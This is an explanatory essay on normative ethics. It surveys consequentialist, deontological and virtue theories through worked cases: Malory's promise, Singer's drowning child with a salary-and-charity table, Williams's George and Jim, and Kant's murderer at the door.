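# Normative ethics frameworks and why no answer to moral questions is universally accepted

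## What a moral theory is and how the main families differ

Normative ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies what makes acts right, outcomes good and people admirable. A normative theory provides a general standard for telling right acts from wrong ones and reasons that explain the verdicts. Philosophers sort most such theories into three families. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists hold that some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than their results. Virtue ethicists start from good character and practical wisdom. All three have able defenders, but none has won general acceptance. John Stuart Mill complained in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people had argued over the criterion of right and wrong for more than two thousand years, and that neither thinkers nor anyone else seemed closer to settling it.

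### Three levels of question

Moral disagreements can be about different things. "Should Malory break a promise to Chris to help Sam?" is a question about a particular case, and many people could answer it without a theory. "Do promises bind us because keeping them does good, or for some other reason?" is a question in normative ethics, because it is about what makes acts right in general. "Is it true that breaking promises is wrong, or do people merely disapprove of it?" belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true.

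Answering a question at one level often doesn't settle the questions at the others. Two people may agree that Malory should help Sam but disagree about why. Two others may both judge acts by their results, though one sees this standard as a fact about the world and the other as a policy that humane people would choose.

### The good and the right

Normative ethics further divides into theories of the good, which cover what is worth having for its own sake, and theories of the right, which cover what people ought to do. Mill called these the "theory of life" and the "theory of morality". His theory of life is that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, and the theory of morality he built on it is that actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness.

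One can accept either half without the other. Someone might believe that happiness is the only good and still refuse to kill an innocent person to produce more of it. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore agreed with earlier utilitarians that right action brings about the most good, but he thought pleasure much too narrow an account of goodness and counted beauty as good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) reports Philip Pettit's suggestion for distinguishing consequentialists, who want people to promote what is valuable, from deontologists, who want people to honour it. For example, a person who promotes honesty would tell one lie to prevent five other people from lying, while a person who honours honesty would not.

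### The three families

Consequentialists begin by asking which available act would have the best results. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, measures results by the total well-being of everyone affected and counts each person equally. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham judged every action by its tendency to increase or reduce happiness, and defined a community's interest as the sum of its members' interests. John Stuart Mill defended and refined the view, insisting that people be as impartial between their own happiness and that of others as a benevolent spectator would be. The third founding text, Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874), starts from the observation that people use different principles and methods to decide what they ought to do.

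Deontologists ask what people owe one another and what nobody may do to anyone. The founding text is Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant required people to act only on rules that could hold as laws for all rational beings, and to respect the rational nature of every person. Many deontologists defend constraints, prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would produce better results. Not all deontologists follow Kant. In the twentieth century, W. D. Ross recognised several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which philosophers often place in or near this family, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it.

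Virtue ethicists are mainly concerned with what sort of person to be. Their main source in the West is Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, and comparable ideas in the East go back to Confucius and Mencius. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue as an excellent, deep-seated trait of character. An honest person, for example, avoids lying because it would be dishonest, and also values honest friends and dislikes tales of successful fraud. Aristotle added practical wisdom, the understanding that lets a well-meaning adult do the right thing where a well-meaning child would get it wrong. His followers connect the virtues with flourishing, or living well as a human being. In Rosalind Hursthouse's modern version of the theory, the right act is the one a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances.

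Consequences, rules and virtues all matter in any plausible moral theory. The families differ over which of these explains the others. A consequentialist can define a virtue as a trait that tends to have good effects, and a deontologist can define it as a trait of people who reliably do their duty. A virtue ethicist rejects both definitions and treats virtue as more basic than consequences or duty.

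### A promise that has become costly to keep

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malory has promised to take Chris grocery shopping. On the way out, Malory gets a call from Sam, whose pipes have broken and who needs help at once. Keeping the promise would leave Sam with a flooding house, so Malory goes to Sam.

Suppose Malory was right to miss a promised shopping trip with Chris to help a friend whose house had flooded. A consequentialist would explain this by comparing the damage to the house with the harm of delaying the trip. The comparison has to include any damage to trust, because, as Mill argued, social life depends on people being able to rely on each other's word, but that damage is likely to be small here, since Chris will probably understand. Ross would have found two prima facie duties, to keep the promise and to help, and judged the duty to help weightier.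 The promise still counts for something on this view, so Malory owes Chris a phone call and another trip. A virtue ethicist would say that a kind and reliable person would go to help the friend and would mind letting Chris down.

If Malory breaks the promise because of an invitation to a more amusing afternoon, rather than burst pipes, each theorist can condemn Malory, again for different reasons. The consequentialist points to Chris's wasted day and the loss of trust, and the virtue ethicist calls the conduct faithless. A Kantian asks what would happen if everybody followed the rule "break a promise whenever something better turns up". Nobody would believe promises any more, so the rule would destroy the practice it exploits. Mill thought that arguments of this type really rely on consequences, because Kant never found a contradiction in the universal adoption of immoral rules, only results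 that no one would choose. Kantians usually reply that Malory's fault is claiming an exception that Malory could not allow to everyone, and that this would be a fault even if no bad consequences followed.

So far the dispute over reasons has made no difference to what Malory should do, but in some cases it can. Suppose Malory promised a dying neighbour, with nobody else in the room, to scatter the neighbour's ashes on a remote island, and the journey turns out to cost a month's wages. No one will ever know if Malory breaks the promise. Most of the consequentialist's reasons for keeping promises no longer apply, though breaking this one might still affect Malory's own habits, and the money could do a lot of good elsewhere. Ross's reason still applies, because Malory did promise. The virtue ethicist has to work out what a loyal person would do in Malory's position, which may not be easy.

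None of this requires Malory to calculate before acting, because a standard of rightness need not also be a method for making decisions. Critics objected that there is no time to work out an act's effects beforehand, and Mill answered that humanity has had its whole past to learn which kinds of act tend to do harm. A consequentialist can therefore advise people to keep their promises out of habit, and a virtuous person can act well without ever thinking about virtue.

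### How philosophers test a theory

The simplest way to test a moral principle is to look for a counterexample, a case in which the principle gives a verdict that seems plainly wrong. Sam's burst pipes are a counterexample to "Always keep your promises." But a counterexample in ethics is rarely conclusive, because the judgement about the case may be mistaken. People have been confident in many moral judgements that they later came to regard as prejudice.

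The dominant method in moral philosophy takes account of this by using principles and judgements to correct each other. John Rawls called it reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as starting from considered judgements, which a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that would account for these judgements and extend them to new cases. Where a principle and a judgement clash, the person has to revise or give up one of them. Malory might amend the principle to "keep your promises unless breaking one prevents serious harm", or might keep an attractive principle and give up the judgement, which philosophers call biting the bullet. The process continues until principles and judgements agree.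 In the narrow version, a person does little more than make existing opinions consistent. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology, any of which may overturn a judgement that had seemed secure.

Two careful people can follow this method correctly and reach different conclusions. Suppose both think that promises matter because of the good they do, yet both feel that Malory is bound by the promise about the ashes. One decides that the feeling is a habit carried over from ordinary promises, where trust is at stake, and dismisses it. The other accepts the feeling and decides that the principle is too simple.

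Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a computer model to find out how much such choices matter. Their ten simulated reasoners classify cases, each a string of five yes-or-no features, and never communicate. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, a reasoner can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the central case or change the tolerance. When the ten reasoners started with different principles, they reached, on average, close to ten different equilibria. A shared starting principle helped, but the reasoners still drifted apart, and they drifted more when they had more intuitions. They came close to agreement only when they also shared such things as the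 order in which they met the cases and their habits for resolving conflicts. The model may exaggerate the drift because a reasoner can never reverse a verdict on a case, so early accidents constrain everything afterwards, whereas real people can change their minds.

A different model gives a milder picture. Andreas Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran simulations in which each reasoner tries to maximise a score:

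Z = 0.55A + 0.35S + 0.10F

Here A measures how well the theory accounts for the reasoner's current commitments, S is higher when the theory implies a lot from few principles, and F measures how close the commitments remain to the original ones. Freivogel paired reasoners with different, randomly generated starting commitments and examined the 2,444 pairs in which each reasoner could reach exactly one full equilibrium. In 648 of them, about a quarter, both reached the same one. Reflection also made reasoners' commitments more compatible. Across the wider set of pairs that reached full equilibria, the share whose commitments were consistent with each other rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end.

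These reasoners worked with seven abstract sentences and could not argue with each other, so we can't use the figures to estimate how much real moral disagreement would survive reflection. But the figures do make it hard to claim that the method guarantees a single answer.

Some critics make the deeper objection that a set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still be false. A person who began with a fixed conviction that random killing is a duty might reach a reflective equilibrium that included it. Defenders reply that a scientist with an unshakable belief in creationism could also follow the outward steps of scientific procedure, and that we do not blame the procedure. This reply seems fair, but it means accepting that being in equilibrium is not enough to make a belief true.

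### Acceptance and truth

The lack of a universally accepted answer to a moral question does not show that no answer is correct, because people could all accept a false theory or mostly reject a true one. Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, can accept that moral disagreement may never end. People who reject realism can likewise accept that everyone might happen to agree.

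Universal acceptance is a lot to expect in any case, because no one can make others accept a first principle. Bentham held that the principle of utility could not be proved, because a chain of proofs has to start somewhere. Mill agreed that ultimate ends cannot be directly proved, but denied that the choice between them is therefore arbitrary, since considerations can still lead a reasonable person to accept or reject a doctrine. He also observed that disputes over the first principles of mathematics cast little doubt on algebra, but he did not think the comparison fully applied to ethics, where one would expect to need the standard before judging particular acts.

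Scanlon advises people who reach conflicting equilibria to find where their reasoning diverged and ask whether either of them made a worse decision there. Often one did, and then the disagreement does not support the idea that any moral view is as good as another. If neither did, both views may be equally well justified, but this leaves open whether one of them is true.

Disagreement may still be evidence about truth. When equally careful people reject a view, those who hold it have some reason to be less confident. Some philosophers go further and make correctness depend on convergence. On Baumgaertner and Lassiter's reading, Michael Smith holds that moral realism can be true only if rational inquirers would come to share a moral view. Anyone who accepts that condition has to treat lasting disagreement as a threat to realism, but only if it would remain among informed and unbiased people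 who had reasoned well. The fact that people disagree now does not establish that they would still disagree under those conditions.

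## The drowning child and what consequentialism demands

In 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into destitute refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong to give them so little. Most people regard such gifts as charity, which is good to give but not wrong to withhold. Singer thought giving was a duty, and tried to derive that duty from premises almost anyone would accept.

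### Singer's argument

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving money to relief organisations, we can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. So we ought to give the money.

Most of the controversy concerns premise 2, which we can call the rescue principle. Singer illustrated it with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by who wades in to save the child will muddy their clothes, but that is trivial compared with the child's death, so they ought to wade in.

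The rescue principle as stated is the strong version, which requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. That would leave a donor almost as poor as a refugee. Singer also offered a moderate version, which requires people to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. A donor could then stop sooner, since reducing one's own family to poverty is arguably significant. But Singer did not count buying new clothes to look well dressed as significant, so even the moderate version would change how most people in rich countries live. He believed the strong version and used the moderate one to show how much follows from a weaker assumption. In a later postscript, he conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that the moderate version is too weak, because someone who sincerely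 believed that dressing fashionably matters morally would owe very little.

Rejecting consequentialism is not enough to escape Singer's conclusion. Kantians and virtue ethicists can agree that starvation is bad, and whether donations prevent it is a question of fact. The rescue principle is closer to consequentialism, because it makes duty depend on how much harm a person could prevent and what they would have to sacrifice. But Singer counted "doing something that is wrong in itself" as a possible sacrifice of comparable importance, so people who believe in moral constraints can accept the principle and still refuse to steal for famine relief. The principle also applies only when there is something bad to prevent, whereas a utilitarian would still want to make happy people happier.

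### The parts of consequentialism

Singer himself leans towards utilitarianism, which combines several separate claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven, and a person could accept most of them without accepting the others. The four parts that matter most here are a theory of value, impartiality, summing and maximising.

There are three main theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists such as Mill and Bentham count only pleasure and pain, and Bentham accepted that push-pin, a simple game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Robert Nozick objected by imagining a machine that gives people the experience of having friends and winning prizes. Users would feel as much pleasure as if the experiences were real, yet many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want actual friends and not just the feeling of having them.

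Preference theorists can explain the refusal, because they hold that people benefit from getting what they want. But a person may want to drink a glass of acid, thinking it is beer. Counting only informed preferences rules out that desire, but not the desire of someone who knowingly wants to count every blade of grass on the street. Other philosophers therefore propose a list of objective goods, such as pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. They then have to justify the list and say how much each item counts. The dispute makes little difference at the pond, because a small child's death is terrible on all three theories.

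Together, impartiality and summing mean that only total well-being matters, however unequally people share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), by the philosopher Brad Hooker, compares two outcomes. In the first, 10,000 people have 1 unit of well-being each and 100,000 have 10 each, which makes 1,010,000 units. In the second, the smaller group has 8 each and the larger group 9, which makes 980,000. A utilitarian has to prefer the first outcome. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, can prefer the second. If the smaller group's units count five times as much, the totals become 1,050,000 and 1,300,000. Summing is even more controversial when small benefits to many people compete with one person's life, or when the outcomes contain different numbers of people.

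Utilitarians who care only about total wellbeing still have a reason to favour the poor, because money usually does more good for people who have less of it. In a cold country, a person's first warm coat helps them far more than their tenth coat.

The last part is maximising. According to act utilitarians, an act is right only if no available alternative would have produced a greater total. Some count actual results, while others count expected results, multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding these up. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills the teenager. Alice acted wrongly if actual results count, though nobody should blame her, but rightly if expected results count.

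### Criterion and decision procedure

Hardly any consequentialist recommends doing all this arithmetic before every act. As with Malory's promise, the standard for whether an act is right (the criterion of rightness) can differ from the method for choosing what to do (the decision procedure). The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to investing. A good investment is judged by its total return, but many people will earn more by buying an index fund than by trying to pick shares that will rise.

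Hooker gives four reasons why calculating the consequences of each act before deciding would have bad results. People often don't know what their acts will lead to, and finding out may take more effort than the decision is worth. They make mistakes, especially in their own favour. And if everyone knew that others would lie or steal whenever they thought the results would be better, nobody could trust anyone. So even philosophers who judge each act by its results typically advise people to follow familiar rules.

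A drawback of this distinction is that someone who follows the best procedure will sometimes miss the act with the best results, and will then have acted wrongly by following the theory's guidance. If blame is also an act to be judged by its effects, it could even be right to blame a person for doing the right thing. Hooker finds this paradoxical, and it is one reason to put rules into the criterion itself.

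### Dana's salary

The differences between these theories are easier to see with numbers. The median full-time worker in the US earned $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, or about $64,000 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). Suppose Dana earns $64,000, has no dependants and takes home $52,000 after tax.

For the cost of saving a life we can use GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, in which the charity evaluator estimates that its grants in 2022–2024 to four health programmes saved lives at an average of $3,500 to $5,500 each. The highest figure is for malaria nets. The price may well rise. Otis Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, notes that more funding lowers what each further dollar achieves. At $5,500 a life, Dana's options include these:

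| Annual gift | Lives saved | Left to live on |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $52,000 |
| $5,500 | 1 | $46,500 |
| $16,500 | 3 | $35,500 |
| $27,500 | 5 | $24,500 |

Suppose Dana could manage on $24,500 by sharing a room and giving up holidays, but any deeper cut would damage Dana's health and cause Dana to lose the job. A maximising act utilitarian would then conclude that Dana must give $27,500 a year and that any smaller gift is wrong, because two more children's lives are worth far more than the comforts lost between the third row and the fourth. The utilitarian doesn't require more only because Dana would then be unable to give anything next year. Singer made the same point about countries, arguing that one that gave away 40 per cent of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it gave less in the end than if it had given 25 per cent. On his moderate version of the rescue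 principle, Dana must give whatever money now goes on things that Dana would admit have no moral significance. If that is $16,500, Dana must save three lives.

Satisficing consequentialists, following Michael Slote, replace "the most good" with "enough good". If saving one life a year is enough, Dana can give $5,500, about 9 per cent of the salary, and spend the rest without doing wrong. But it is hard to see why one life a year should be enough, rather than two, or one every two years. Critics such as Ben Bradley also object that satisficers allow people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose another donor offers to match Dana's gift if Dana ticks a box. Dana has already done enough, so it seems Dana may leave the box blank and let a second child die. A satisficer could reply that people may do less than the best only when doing the best would require a sacrifice. That sounds right, but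 then the size of the sacrifice justifies stopping, rather than the fact that Dana has done enough good.

Hooker's rule consequentialism instead makes an act wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one with the greatest expected value, assuming about 90 per cent of people in each new generation come to accept it. The burdens of teaching the code count too. Suppose an easy code would produce *n* units of good once accepted, and a more demanding one would produce *n* + 5. If teaching the easy code uses up 1 unit and teaching the demanding one uses up 7, the easy code has the greater net value, *n* − 1 against *n* − 2. Children start out caring mostly about themselves and a few others, so training them to make large sacrifices for strangers again and again would be very burdensome. Hooker therefore expects the best code to require people to help those in need even when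 their sacrifices add up to a significant amount over a lifetime, but not to require more than that. If the code set the amount at a tenth of income, Dana would owe $6,400.

That is close to the satisficer's figure, but it depends on an imaginary world in which most people accept the code. Singer had already attacked a similar argument that someone might have made in 1971: "If everyone like me gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so I need only give £5." He replied that this would follow only if everyone else actually gave £5, and they weren't going to. Dana likewise lives among people who mostly give much less than a tenth.

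Hooker's code also includes a rule to prevent disasters, which overrides the ordinary rules. According to GiveWell (2026), more than four million young children die in low- and middle-income countries every year, most from preventable causes. If that counts as a disaster, Dana may owe far more than $6,400, so Hooker needs some way to limit the rule. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard, 2022) examines when the rule would require extreme self-sacrifice. *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness* (Sauchelli, 2025) addresses the wider, still disputed question of whether rule consequentialists have a good answer to demandingness.

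### Demandingness

Many people will think a theory must be false if it requires Dana to give away more than half of a $52,000 income. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a smaller case, in which someone with dirty but serviceable shoes spends $100 on a new pair instead of giving the money to a charity that would use it to save a life. Buying the shoes doesn't seem wrong, even though giving the money seems admirable.

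Singer answered that the conclusion is a criticism of our ordinary standards, not of the argument. He also considered a more practical objection, from Sidgwick and the philosopher J. O. Urmson, that people will stop obeying a moral code altogether if it is too demanding. Singer replied that what people can manage depends on what those around them expect. Giving half will seem ridiculous where a rich person looks generous for giving 5 per cent, but it might not in a society with other habits. In any case, the objection is about what to demand of others, so Dana can't use it as a reason to give less.

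Other consequentialists try to soften the verdict. Mill held that an act is wrong only if the person deserves some punishment for it, even if that punishment is just a bad conscience. Punishing people for giving too little would often do no good, so it might not be wrong for Dana to give less than Dana ought to. Scalar consequentialists such as Alastair Norcross drop the line between right and wrong and only rank acts. To them, giving $10,000 is better than giving $1,000, which is better than giving $100, but there is no fact about which gift is required. This removes the excessive demand, but it doesn't tell Dana how much Dana must give.

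People with money to spare have a reason to distrust their feeling that buying the shoes is permissible. In reflective equilibrium, the judgements that count are those made by people with nothing to gain from the answer, and people with spare money have a lot to gain from this one. That isn't a reason to ignore the feeling, though, since someone too poor to give anything might also think that Dana can buy the shoes.

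### George, Jim and integrity

Bernard Williams was concerned more with what happens to people's own commitments under utilitarianism than with how much it asks of them. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) he described George, a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague can get George work in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. In Williams's other case, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes across a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free; otherwise all twenty will die.

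A utilitarian will normally conclude that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams disagreed about George, but thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. In both cases, he objected to the idea that the answer is obvious. To a utilitarian it makes no difference in itself that Jim would be the killer, or that George would spend his working life on something he detests. Williams traced this to what he called negative responsibility, the assumption that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. Anyone who accepts it must be ready to abandon any commitment, however deep, whenever other people's actions mean that abandoning it would have better consequences. Williams thought this separates people from their own actions and convictions, and so attacks their integrity.

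The objection applies to Dana too. Suppose Dana has spent ten years building up a local choir and pays for the hall. Under the strong rescue principle, Dana would have to stop paying, because there is always another child the money could save.

Utilitarians can reply that George's misery counts in the total. But he would be miserable only because he thinks the work is wrong, so this reply seems to miss the point. A better reply relies on the distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure. A world of people with strong attachments may well be happier than a world of calculators, so a utilitarian can want Dana to love the choir and George to hate weapons. The same reply helps with a later example of Williams's, in which a man can save either his drowning wife or a drowning stranger. If he stopped to calculate before saving his wife, he would have "one thought too many". Utilitarians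 can agree that he shouldn't calculate. But their criterion still makes George's refusal wrong if the weapons research goes faster without him, which is the verdict Williams rejected.

Some consequentialists go further and let people rank outcomes from their own point of view, so that Jim can rank a killing by Jim as worse than a killing by the captain. That could also permit George's refusal. But if Dana's own comforts outweighed a stranger's life in the same way, Dana would be wrong to give the money away, and hardly anyone believes that.

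The villagers' own commitments matter too, and these will end if Jim refuses. Williams's verdict on Jim allows for this. His examples seem to support only a limited conclusion. They make it hard to believe that only results matter, but they don't establish how many lives a person's integrity is worth.

### Distance and repeated need

The child in the pond is nearby, while the children Dana could save are far away. Singer admitted that people are more likely to help someone they can see, but denied that this affects what they ought to do. Distance used to matter indirectly, because people knew little about needs far away and could do little about them, but relief organisations have changed that. If the passer-by could save a child in a pond ten thousand miles away by pressing a button, few people would think it fine to walk on, which suggests that distance doesn't matter in itself. Doubt about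 whether the money will help, or the thought that others are responsible, usually comes with distance and may matter more. Singer thought the presence of others was no excuse either, since a passer-by has just as much reason to save the child when several people are standing around the pond doing nothing.

Repeated need is harder to dismiss. A passer-by ruins one set of clothes, but Dana could save a child every year. If Dana walked past a pond with a new drowning child in it every morning, Dana might reasonably ask for a morning off after two hundred rescues. Yet the child in the pond that morning would be in as much danger as the first, and Dana's clothes would cost no more than before. The strong rescue principle considers only what Dana would sacrifice in the next rescue, given how much Dana has left, whereas Hooker's rule counts everything Dana has already given. They therefore disagree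 about whether past sacrifices can reduce what a person owes now. The single pond case can't settle this because the passer-by hasn't made any earlier sacrifices.

### Does rule consequentialism collapse?

Suppose the best code includes "Keep your promises", and Dana could do slightly more good by breaking one. Adding an exception for that case would seem to improve the code's results. So would adding one for the next such case, and so on, until the rules permit and forbid exactly what an act consequentialist would. If Hooker refuses to add the exceptions, he seems to be telling people to follow rules for the sake of good results even when breaking them would have better results. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, presents this as a dilemma in which the theory either collapses into act consequentialism or is inconsistent.

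Hooker can answer the charge of collapse with his point about the difficulty of teaching a code. Nobody could learn a code with thousands of exceptions, and people would trust each other less if everyone had learned to break promises whenever it seemed best. The code with the best results is therefore fairly simple, and it will sometimes forbid the act that would have the best results.

Hooker replies to the charge of inconsistency by arguing that a rule consequentialist need not have an overriding aim of maximising the good. One can accept the theory because it fits our considered judgements better than its rivals do and explains them by a single principle. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, judges that this defeats the most common forms of the objection. But this defence makes the theory depend heavily on those judgements, including the judgement that Dana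 may keep most of the money, which Singer would say is the point in dispute.

### What each side gives up

Everyone in this dispute agrees that it is bad when people die of hunger or malaria. Someone who thinks that aid doesn't work can reject the factual premise, but would have to show what is wrong with the evidence for malaria nets and vaccines. Anyone else who thinks that Dana may keep most of the salary has to reject or restrict the rescue principle, at least in its strong version. Satisficers do this by rejecting maximising, and Hooker does it by rejecting the idea that each act should be judged by its own results. Williams rejects negative responsibility, and with it the demand that Dana treat the choir as just one project among everyone's. Those who think that distance matters limit the principle to people nearby. Singer and the maximising utilitarians keep all the premises and reject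 the common belief that Dana does nothing wrong by buying new shoes.

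## The murderer at the door and duties that do not depend on results

The dispute over Dana's salary is about how much good a person must do. Deontologists also ask which acts are wrong even when they would do good. Immanuel Kant gave an especially strict answer about lying, and philosophers still disagree over whether his theory commits him to it.

### Kant's reply to Constant

In 1796 the French politician and author Benjamin Constant published a pamphlet arguing that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. As proof he cited a "German philosopher" who thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether our friend was hiding in our house. According to Allen Wood's introduction (2012) to *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, Karl Friedrich Cramer, the editor of the German translation, added a note saying that Constant meant Kant. Jens Timmermann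 (2025) points out in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* that Kant had never published such a view. But Kant accepted the charge and defended the view in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797).

Constant thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Kant replied that the duty to be truthful makes no distinction between persons. He also stipulated that the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no. Timmermann explains that the murderer is threatening to kill the householder too, so silence is not a way out. (Neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door, though most philosophers now picture one.)

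Kant argued that even a well-meant lie wrongs humanity in general, because it undermines the credibility of statements and so the basis of all contracts. He also argued that a liar is to blame for the harm a lie leads to, whereas someone who tells the truth is not to blame for whatever follows. Suppose the householder says that the friend is out, and the friend has in fact just slipped away. If the murderer then leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him, Kant held that the householder is to blame for the death.

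Neither argument is strong. One lie to a murderer will hardly shake anyone's faith in contracts. Timmermann calls the argument about contracts woefully inadequate and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis. The story of the friend in the street shows that a lie can lead to harm, but the truth can too, and much more predictably. If Kant has a good case, it has to come from his general theory.

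### The test of universal law

Kant called the supreme principle of morality the Categorical Imperative. A hypothetical imperative tells people how to get something they want, as in "Tell the truth if you want to be trusted." A categorical imperative binds them whatever they want. In the *Groundwork*, Kant's first formula tells people to act only on a maxim that they could also will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and we can write it as "In circumstances C, I will do A in order to achieve E." The test has four steps:

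1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts that way.
3. Ask whether such a world is conceivable. If not, there is a contradiction in conception.
4. If it is conceivable, ask whether you could consistently will it. If not, there is a contradiction in the will.

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and knows he could never repay a loan. His maxim is "When I need money, I will borrow it by promising to repay it, though I know I never will." The maxim fails at step 3 because, if everyone acted on it, no lender would believe such promises and nobody could borrow money by making them.

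One answer to Mill's complaint that this test relies on consequences is to interpret the contradiction as practical, as Christine Korsgaard does in *The Right to Lie* (1986). The man's method works only because most other people don't use it, which is true even if his own lie does no harm.

Step 4 rules out other maxims. A rich man sees people in great need and decides never to help anyone. Kant admitted that the human race could survive in a world where everyone lived like this. But the man could not consistently will such a world, because he may one day need help and would have willed away any hope of getting it.

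Maxims that fail at step 3 violate perfect duties, which require or rule out particular acts. Those that fail only at step 4 violate imperfect duties, which give people an aim but leave open how, and how far, to pursue it. Kant illustrated both kinds:

| | Towards oneself | Towards others |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect duty | Not to kill oneself to escape misery | Not to make lying promises |
| Imperfect duty | To develop one's talents | To help people in need |

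Kant's duty to help would therefore require less of Dana than Singer's view does. Dana must make other people's happiness an aim, but the duty does not specify how much to give. Perfect duties take priority over imperfect ones, so if lying breaks a perfect duty, the householder cannot justify a lie by appealing to the imperfect duty to help a friend.

### What is the householder's maxim?

Kant did not go through these steps in his reply to Constant, but we can. The householder's maxim might be "When a murderer asks where the victim is, I will lie to save the victim." If everyone did this, murderers would stop believing the answers, and the lie would no longer save anyone. The maxim seems to fail just as the lying promise did.

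Korsgaard argues that the lie passes Kant's universal law test. A murderer who hopes to learn something by asking must assume that the householder doesn't know he is a murderer. He would therefore believe the answer even if he knew that everybody lies to murderers, so the lie would still work if everyone told it.

Alexander Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, replies that the murderer does know he is a murderer. If it were a universal law that people lie to murderers, he could infer that he was about to hear a lie. Korsgaard's argument needs a different maxim, "Lie to people you *believe* to be murderers." Pruss thinks maxims are normally about the world, not the agent's beliefs. Someone who wants to learn from the wise won't be satisfied with people who only seem wise. Similarly, the householder wants to lie to murderers, and would be glad to be corrected if the visitor was harmless.

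But Pruss then has to imagine a world in which people lie to every murderer, including those they have no reason to suspect. He accepts this, because Kant asked us to treat the maxim as a law of nature, and a law of nature could make people lie without knowing why. This is an odd test of the householder's policy, since nobody could adopt a policy of lying to murderers they can't recognise.

The disagreement shows a general problem with the formula, which is that the result depends on how people describe an act, and they can describe any act in many ways. Pruss imagines someone who wants to kill a noisy neighbour and adopts the maxim of murdering all men who play the piano loudly at night, trained as accountants and are exactly 181.223904 cm tall. Only one man fits, so everyone could follow this maxim without defeating its purpose. The usual answer is that a maxim has to state the person's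 real reasons, and the neighbour's height isn't one of them. This rules out the absurd maxims but doesn't settle the dispute between Korsgaard and Pruss, because both of their maxims are plausible accounts of why the householder lies.

### The formula of humanity

Kant's formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He used "humanity" to mean the capacity to choose one's ends by reason. Using people is not wrong in itself. Dana uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver has agreed to do the job.

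Korsgaard turns the formula into a test of whether the other person *could* agree to what is being done, not whether they would like it. A lender who believes a false promise can't agree to it, because they don't know what is really being offered. A lender who sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway is making a gift rather than accepting a false promise.

A lie to the murderer fails this test, since it works only if he doesn't know that it is a lie. His wickedness makes no difference, because he too has the capacity for rational choice that the formula requires us to respect. On Korsgaard's reading, then, one formula permits this lie and the other forbids it, although Kant thought the two were equivalent.

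Her solution is a two-level theory that borrows Rawls's distinction between ideal theory, which assumes that everyone will act justly, and non-ideal theory, which doesn't. The formula of humanity describes how people should treat one another in ordinary life. Someone may depart from it when living up to it would make them a tool of evil, but they may never violate the formula of universal law. The householder then has reason to lie both from the duty to help the friend and from self-respect, because the murderer is trying to exploit the householder's honesty.

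Many people would say more simply that we may lie when the truth would have very bad results. Korsgaard objects that this leaves open how bad the results have to be, and if very bad results can justify a lie, it is hard to see why slightly bad ones can't. Her theory avoids this problem by making the permission depend on the other person's deceit or force.

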